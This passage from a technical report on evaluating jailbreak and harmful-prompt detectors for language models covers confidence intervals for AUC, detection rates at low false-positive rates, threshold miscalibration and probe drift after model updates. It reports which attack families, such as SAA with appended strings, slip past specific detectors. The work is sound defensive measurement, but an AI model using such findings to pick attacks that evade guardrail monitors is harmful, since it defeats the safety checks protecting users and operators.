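Sensitivity analysis replaces the untestable assumption with a range. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, suppose that the odds of the outcome are e^η times as high in the target as in the source for every item with the same features. The probability m then becomes

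m_η = e^η m / (1 + m(e^η − 1)).

An η of zero means no violation. The data cannot determine η, so the analyst repeats the estimate for a range of values chosen to give plausible shares of positive items in the target. If the true share is known from another source, it determines η. The analysis was developed for average losses such as squared error, but m_η can also replace m in the outcome-model formula for the AUC.

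Suppose a detector sorts 10,000 target prompts into three grades, and an outcome model fitted to source data predicts how many are harmful.

| Detector's grade | Prompts | Predicted share harmful | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Medium | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Low | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

The estimated AUC is 0.954. If the odds of harm are five times as high for every prompt, the share of harmful traffic rises from 1.9% to 4.6%, but the AUC falls only to 0.928.

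A uniform change is a mild violation, because it raises the odds of harm equally for detected and missed attacks. Attackers who study the detector will make harmful prompts more common among those it scores low. To allow for this, we can let each prompt's odds of being harmful differ from the prediction by any factor up to Γ, in either direction. The AUC is lowest when the odds are multiplied by Γ below some cut-off score and divided by Γ above it, so we can find the lowest AUC by trying every cut-off.

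| Γ | Harmful prompts among the 9,000 graded low | Lowest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.879 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.801 |

At Γ = 5, only 1 in 200 low-graded prompts is harmful, yet the AUC may be as low as 0.80. In this worst case, 1.3% of all prompts are harmful, which is less than predicted, so we would not have detected the low AUC even if we had known the overall share accurately.

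These bounds leave out sampling error. To include it, we compute a confidence limit at each Γ and report the smallest Γ at which the conclusion changes. A developer who needs an AUC of at least 0.90 could then say that the claim is robust to a doubling of the odds but not to a tripling. The developer would still have to judge whether a tripling is plausible.

### Labelling a small random sample

Having people label a random sample of the target population avoids many of these problems. The labels follow the current policy and the sample reflects current attacks, so the estimate doesn't need the covariate shift assumption that the link between prompts and labels is unchanged. Prediction-powered inference can still use a language model's labels for the rest of the traffic. If the model's labels are poor, the interval is wider but remains valid in large samples.

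Harmful prompts are rare, so a random 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts above would contain only about 19 of them, and perhaps one from the low grade. Reviewing mostly high-graded prompts would find many more, but it would hardly improve the AUC estimate. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how many harmful prompts are in the low grade, because each of them ranks below or level with most benign prompts.

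So it makes sense to use most of the labels on low-graded prompts. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen low-graded prompts and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit for the share of harmful prompts in that grade is 0.3%, or about 27 among 9,000. If the predictions for the other two grades are right, the AUC is then at least 0.911.

The labels from the random sample can also be used to check the estimates made without them. If weighting the old benchmark gives an AUC of 0.95 with a narrow interval, but the AUC estimated from the new labels is clearly below 0.90, then at least one assumption behind the weighting is wrong. The misranked prompts are the first place to look for the reason.

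## Detection rates at low false-positive rates, partial AUC and average precision

The AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. A company that can flag at most 1% of benign prompts uses only the first hundredth of that range, which contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can therefore have any TPR from 0 to 96% at an FPR of 1%, and even an AUC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of only 50% there.

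*PSA*, a forum post about classifiers that detect misaligned AI behaviour, uses an example from privacy research to show that AUC can hide differences at low FPRs. One attack confidently extracts a secret from 1 person in 1,000 and guesses for everyone else. Another does slightly better than chance on everyone. Both can have an AUC of 0.5005, but only the first is dangerous. The post recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes so that its left edge is visible.

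The TPR at a fixed FPR is the simplest alternative to the AUC. Partial AUC averages the TPR over a short range of FPRs, such as 0 to 1%. Average precision is based on the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, so it also depends on how common harmful prompts are. All three have wider confidence intervals than the AUC because they depend on the few benign prompts with the highest scores.

### The TPR at a fixed FPR

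If the threshold is fixed in advance, the TPR and FPR are ordinary proportions, and an interval for a proportion, such as Wilson's, works for each. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that the two estimates are independent, since the TPR uses only positive items and the FPR only negative ones. The two intervals form a rectangle around the operating point, and each needs about 97.5% coverage for the rectangle to have 95%.

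The TPR at an FPR of 1% differs from the TPR at a fixed threshold because we have to estimate its threshold from benign prompts. Robin and colleagues computed both kinds of interval for a clinical score in patients with brain haemorrhage. At one fixed threshold, the TPR interval ran from 26% to 54% and the FPR interval from 1.1% to 11%. At a fixed FPR of 10%, the TPR interval ran from 33% to 69%. They warn against reporting the TPR interval for a fixed threshold without the FPR interval.

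The variance of the detection rate at a fixed FPR has two sources. Let u be the intended FPR, m the number of harmful prompts and n the number of benign prompts.

1. We set the threshold so that a share u of the n benign prompts score above it. Its true FPR differs from u by a random error with a variance of about u(1 − u)/n.
2. This error moves the operating point along the ROC curve. The true TPR changes by the error times the slope of the curve at u, so its variance is the squared slope times u(1 − u)/n.
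3. We then measure the TPR on m harmful prompts, which adds the usual variance of a proportion, TPR(1 − TPR)/m.

The errors come from different prompts, so their variances add:

Var ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/m + slope² × u(1 − u)/n.

Zhou and Qin (2003) derive this formula in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity* from an idea that Kristian Linnet published in 1987. They write the slope as the density of scores for positive examples at the threshold divided by the density for negative examples. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011) prove the normal approximation for large samples in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, if both densities are continuous and positive and the slope is bounded.

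The table applies the formula to a detector with an AUC of 0.95, tested on 500 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. The scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread.

| FPR | TPR | Slope | Standard error from attacks | Standard error from threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 15 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 88 | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.090 |

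At an FPR of 1%, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. Collecting more attacks would hardly narrow it, because uncertainty in the threshold alone contributes 0.047. An interval that ignores this uncertainty would be less than half as wide as it should be. Zhou and Qin cite Linnet's finding that the coverage of such intervals can fall far below 95%.

The slope is hard to estimate from data, because few benign scores lie near a strict threshold. Zhou and Qin avoid it with a bootstrap:

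1. Resample the harmful and the benign prompts separately, with replacement.
2. Set the threshold again from the resampled benign prompts.
3. Count the resampled harmful prompts above it, add 1.92 to the count and divide by m + 3.84. This adds roughly two detected and two missed attacks, which pulls the result toward one half.
4. Repeat 500 times. The interval is the mean of the results plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

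With 20 items per class, an FPR of 20% and a true TPR of 93%, this interval contained the true TPR in 92.6% of simulations, compared with 71.3% for the BCa bootstrap. On the melanoma data that Qin and Zhou later used for their AUC interval, the estimated TPR at an FPR of 10% was 0.71. The new interval ran from 0.285 to 0.934, while the BCa interval ran from 1 to 1 and so excluded the estimate.

*A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) calls Zhou and Qin's method the recommended one and proposes two alternatives. Zhou and Qin tested only FPRs of 10% and 20% with at most 50 items per class, and they found coverage unsatisfactory in small samples when the true TPR was 95% or higher. Their results are weak evidence about how well the method works for a jailbreak detector at an FPR of 1%.

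### When the curve is steep

Tehabsim and colleagues found a case where the threshold matters far more than the number of attacks. They ran the detector MTK on the language model Llama-2 against 500 prompts from the SAA attack. It detected 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. They measured these FPRs on 500 benign prompts, so the higher FPR corresponds to flagging just 11 more benign prompts.

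The average slope between the two points is (1.000 − 0.114)/(0.076 − 0.054), or about 40. They set the threshold on about 1,000 benign prompts for a target of 5%, which gives the realised FPR a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.0069. The two standard errors are then

- from the threshold: 40 × 0.0069 = 0.28
- from the sample of attacks: √(0.114 × 0.886/500) = 0.014.

An interval based only on the 500 attacks runs from 0.09 to 0.14. The full formula gives −0.43 to 0.66, which is not useful either. It treats the ROC curve as a straight line near the threshold, but this curve is low on one side of the operating point and climbs steeply on the other.

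The normal approximation also becomes unreliable at very low FPRs. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) derives a similar interval for randomised experiments. Its variance estimate is guaranteed to be accurate in large samples only for a fixed FPR, not for one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 benign prompts, 1/√n is about 3%, which is above the usual 1% target.

Fortunately, we know the exact distribution of the realised FPR without any assumption about the shape of the scores. If we used a randomly drawn benign prompt's score as the threshold, the resulting FPR would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A calibration set of n independent benign prompts therefore gives n random points on that range, and choosing the (k + 1)th highest score selects the (k + 1)th smallest point. If scores do not tie, the realised FPR has the distribution

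FPR ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k),

with mean (k + 1)/(n + 1). The table gives the range that contains the realised FPR 95% of the time when exactly the target share of calibration prompts score above the threshold.

| Target FPR | Benign prompts | 95% range of the realised FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.55% to 1.8% |
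| 1% | 5,000 | 0.76% to 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02% to 0.56% |

For SAA on Llama-2, the range is 3.8% to 6.5%. If the curve is straight between the two measured points, the TPR could be anywhere from 0.11 or less to about 0.57, depending only on which 1,000 benign prompts set the threshold. These TPR bounds are approximate because the measured FPR of 5.4% has a standard error of one percentage point.

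The beta distribution also shows how to set a threshold whose FPR is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 benign prompts, we would use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead of the eleventh. The smallest calibration set that allows this has 299 prompts, and the threshold is then the highest score among them. As with the AUC, clustered prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

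We can build an interval for the TPR on the same principle. With 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold with a true FPR of 1% lies between the 19th-highest and 4th-highest benign scores with probability at least 97.5%. We compute the TPR at both scores, then take a lower Clopper–Pearson limit for the smaller TPR and an upper limit for the larger, each with a 1.25% chance of error. The interval has at least 95% coverage because the TPR can only fall as the threshold rises. For the normal detector in the earlier table, it would run from about 0.32 to 0.65, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 from the variance formula. This method doesn't require an estimate of the ROC curve's slope and remains valid where the curve is steep.

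### Thresholds set on the wrong benign prompts

All of these calculations assume that the calibration prompts resemble the benign traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when they do not, using the same four language models and twelve attack families as before. They ran the simple text-unpredictability baseline and four detectors that read a language model's internal state (MTK, a linear probe, GradSafe and HiddenDetect). GradSafe compares the changes a prompt would make to the model's weights in training with those from known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the model's internal activity for signs of refusal.

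Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% to 27.2%. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% and GradSafe 7.8% to 30.4%, while HiddenDetect exceeded 5% on three of the four language models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%.

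Dolly prompts receive lower scores than real users' prompts, so they produce a threshold that is too low. Chance cannot explain most of the high FPRs. If only chance were at work, a threshold set on 200 calibration prompts would have a true FPR above 8.3% only one time in twenty, and measuring the FPR on 500 further prompts raises that limit to about 9%. Most of the measured rates were above 9%, even after a correction for testing many combinations. The small number of Dolly prompts was not the cause either, because equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs.

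When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, MTK's FPR on separate ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. With these thresholds, the linear probe's average TPR over the twelve families dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates had depended on flagging far more benign prompts than intended.

The averages also hide large differences between families with similar AUCs. The table shows MTK's results at the 5% target.

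| Language model | Attack family | AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Llama-2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-2 | JailJudge | 0.895 | 54.8% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | JailJudge | 0.918 | 55.0% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.942 and normally distributed scores, with equal spread for attacks and benign prompts, would catch 73% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4%. MTK caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts because their scores are bunched just below the threshold. The AUC shows this, since one minus the AUC is the average, over all attacks, of the share of benign prompts that score higher. For SAA this average is 5.8% on Llama-2 and 8.2% on Llama-3, so a typical SAA prompt scores just below a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts.

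The single request shared by all 500 SAA prompts does not fully explain the bunching. On the 850 prompts with different requests, MTK detected 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the appended strings, it detected 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, respectively. On Llama-2, removing the strings raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.979.

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector had an average TPR above 41.6%. The detectors also ranked differently at this target. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUC than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938) and a higher TPR at the 5% target (74% against 68%), but at the 1% target it caught 17% of attacks while the probe caught 42%. On Llama-2, the simple unpredictability baseline had an average AUC of only 0.574, but at the 1% target it caught 17% of attacks, more than MTK's 12.5%.

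The TPR can also depend heavily on a detector's reference data. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference bank on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA ranged from 0 to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the bank's malicious prompts with SAA-style prompts. On Llama-3, this raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, it lowered both SAA detection, from 44% to 32%, and the average for the other families, from 47% to 10%. An interval for one released configuration does not include this variation.

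These TPRs count attack prompts, including those that would have failed anyway. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. The share of harm prevented could therefore be higher or lower than the TPR.

### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also become wrong when the prompts stay the same, for example when a company replaces the language model that a linear probe reads with a newer version. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect of keeping the same probe and threshold after such an update.

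They trained probes on the older version of a public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and ran the same probes on the newer version. They did this for 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. Each comparison used five probe seeds and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUC before | AUC after |
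|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct, Aegis 2.0 data | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo-2, base to first instruction-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of those two figures because it is an average over the random divisions. No AUC in the 18 comparisons changed by more than 0.0058. In the last row, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the probe missed most attacks.

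The FPR at least doubled in 8 of the first 9 comparisons. Shire and Kim selected the updates for the other 9 by a rule fixed in advance, and in those the FPR at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups also differ in the kind of update and the prompt format, so we cannot tell which difference explains the contrast. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

The AUC hardly changes because an update mostly moves all the scores together. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the FPR goes from 1% to about 15%, but the AUC stays the same.

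Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the new FPR by shifting and stretching the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. In 63 tests on the second group of updates, at several layers of each model, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90.5% of the time. Shifting alone was this accurate 73% of the time. In the 22 tests where the FPR moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full prediction was right 77% of the time.

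They also compared ways to notice the problem across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or halved.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from the mean and spread of stored benign prompts' scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
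| FPR counted on the stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Neither of the last two checks needs new labels. Repairing the threshold is just as simple and involves running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair works only if the stored prompts still resemble the benign traffic.

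In the first row of the table, the TPR after the repair was 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. The apparent jump to 79.1% came entirely from the higher FPR. The nearly constant AUC correctly reflected that the probe ranked prompts almost as well as before.

### Partial AUC

The TPR can change abruptly with the threshold, so averaging it over a range of FPRs may help. The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to an FPR of u₀, and dividing it by u₀ gives the average TPR over that range. In the nine-prompt example, the area up to an FPR of 0.4 is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, so the average TPR is 0.30 / 0.4 = 0.75.

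A classifier that scores at random has a partial AUC of u₀²/2, and a perfect one has u₀. Robin and colleagues' software can rescale the result so that these become 0.5 and 1:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − u₀²/2) / (u₀ − u₀²/2)].

This is 0.84 for the nine prompts. That figure is not comparable with a full AUC, because the two can be quite different for the same detector.

Robin and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the partial AUC with a stratified bootstrap, recalculating the partial area in each resample. Their clinical score had a partial AUC of 0.031 (interval 0.016 to 0.050) for FPRs up to 10%. This corresponds to an average TPR of 31% over that range (interval 16% to 50%).

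We can also adapt DeLong's formula. For each harmful prompt, let a be u₀ minus the share of benign prompts that score above it, or zero if that is negative. For each benign prompt above the threshold for u₀, let b be the TPR at that threshold minus the TPR at the prompt's own score, and let b be zero for all other benign prompts. Then

Var ≈ variance of a / m + variance of b / n.

When u₀ = 1, this is DeLong's variance for the full AUC. Unlike the variance of a single TPR, it does not depend on the slope of the curve, so an abrupt rise near the threshold affects it much less.

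The number of benign prompts is still a limitation, since an FPR range up to 1% contains only five of 500 prompts. Published simulations mostly cover easier cases. *Nonparametric Methodology for the Time-Dependent Partial Area under the ROC Curve* (2011) reports coverage between 93% and 96% for 500 or 1,000 people in a medical follow-up setting. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) restricts the area by a minimum TPR as well as a maximum FPR. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage with 80 to 200 items per class, but the maximum FPR was 70% to 90%, and coverage was better for larger regions.

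The range chosen for a partial AUC can determine which detector looks better. Robin and colleagues compared the clinical score with a blood marker and found almost equal partial AUCs at FPRs up to 10% (0.031 and 0.030). Where the TPR was above 90%, the score was clearly better (0.043 against 0.014). An evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing the curves, based on the FPR that the company can accept.

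### Average precision

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. If a share π of all traffic is harmful, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

A detector with a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% has a precision of 98% on a test set where half the prompts are harmful. Its precision falls to 34% if one prompt in a hundred is harmful, and to 0.5% if one in ten thousand is.

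To calculate average precision, we set the threshold at each harmful prompt's score in turn, compute the precision and average the results. In the nine-prompt example, the first three harmful prompts score above every benign one, so the precision at each of their scores is 1. At the fourth's score, four of the six flagged prompts are harmful, so the precision is 0.667. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.667)/4 = 0.92. If each benign prompt appeared a hundred times, the last precision would be 4/204 and the average would fall to 0.75, while the AUC would stay at 0.90. Average precision from a balanced benchmark therefore does not apply to traffic in which harmful prompts are rare.

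We can correct for this by calculating precision from a π chosen for the target population and the TPR and FPR measured at each harmful prompt's score. A stratified bootstrap of that calculation gives an interval. If π is an estimate, each resample should also draw a new value for it.

For precision at a fixed FPR, Koopmeiners and Feng give a formula that treats π as known. The standard error is that of the TPR multiplied by

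π(1 − π)u / [π × TPR + (1 − π)u]².

With π = 1%, a TPR of 0.50 and the earlier standard error of 0.052, the multiplier is 0.45 and the interval for the precision runs from about 29% to 38%. This interval applies only if the threshold's FPR is exactly 1%. A threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts could have an FPR from 0.55% to 1.8%, and the normal detector's precision would be 43% at the lower FPR and 25% at the higher one.

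When harmful prompts are rare, the bootstrap can miss large errors in estimated precision. In the nine-prompt example, three harmful prompts outscore all five benign ones, so the estimated precision at their scores is 1 for any π and in every resample. Even if 300 benign prompts all scored lower than some attack, the true FPR at that attack's score could still be as high as 1%. At that FPR, if one prompt in ten thousand were harmful, the true precision would be 1% or less, despite an estimate of 1. Estimating average precision when harm is this rare requires tens of thousands of benign prompts.

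### The case for keeping the AUC

The same shortage of benign prompts is one reason to keep reporting the AUC. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and benign prompts, and a new training method raises its AUC from 0.95 to 0.96. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% then rises from 50% to 56%. With 500 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the improvement is about 1.8 times the standard error of a single AUC but only 1.1 times that of a single TPR. The improvement is easier to detect with the AUC because the AUC uses every prompt. This argument depends on the two ROC curves having a similar shape, which was not true of MTK and the linear probe on Llama-3.

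The AUC also helps explain a low TPR. On Llama-3, both MTK and HiddenDetect missed nearly all SAA prompts at the 5% FPR target. MTK's AUC on these prompts was 0.918, so it should catch many of them if a somewhat higher FPR is allowed. HiddenDetect's AUC was 0.090, so it ranked SAA prompts below most benign ones, and no usable threshold would help. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore keep the AUC as a measure of ranking, alongside the TPR for each family and the FPR on realistic traffic.

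Shire and Kim's results also support using AUC and FPR for different purposes. An update multiplied the FPR by fifteen. The AUC could not show this increase, but it did show that the probe still separated harmful from benign prompts. A company with both measurements would know to reset the threshold instead of training a new probe.
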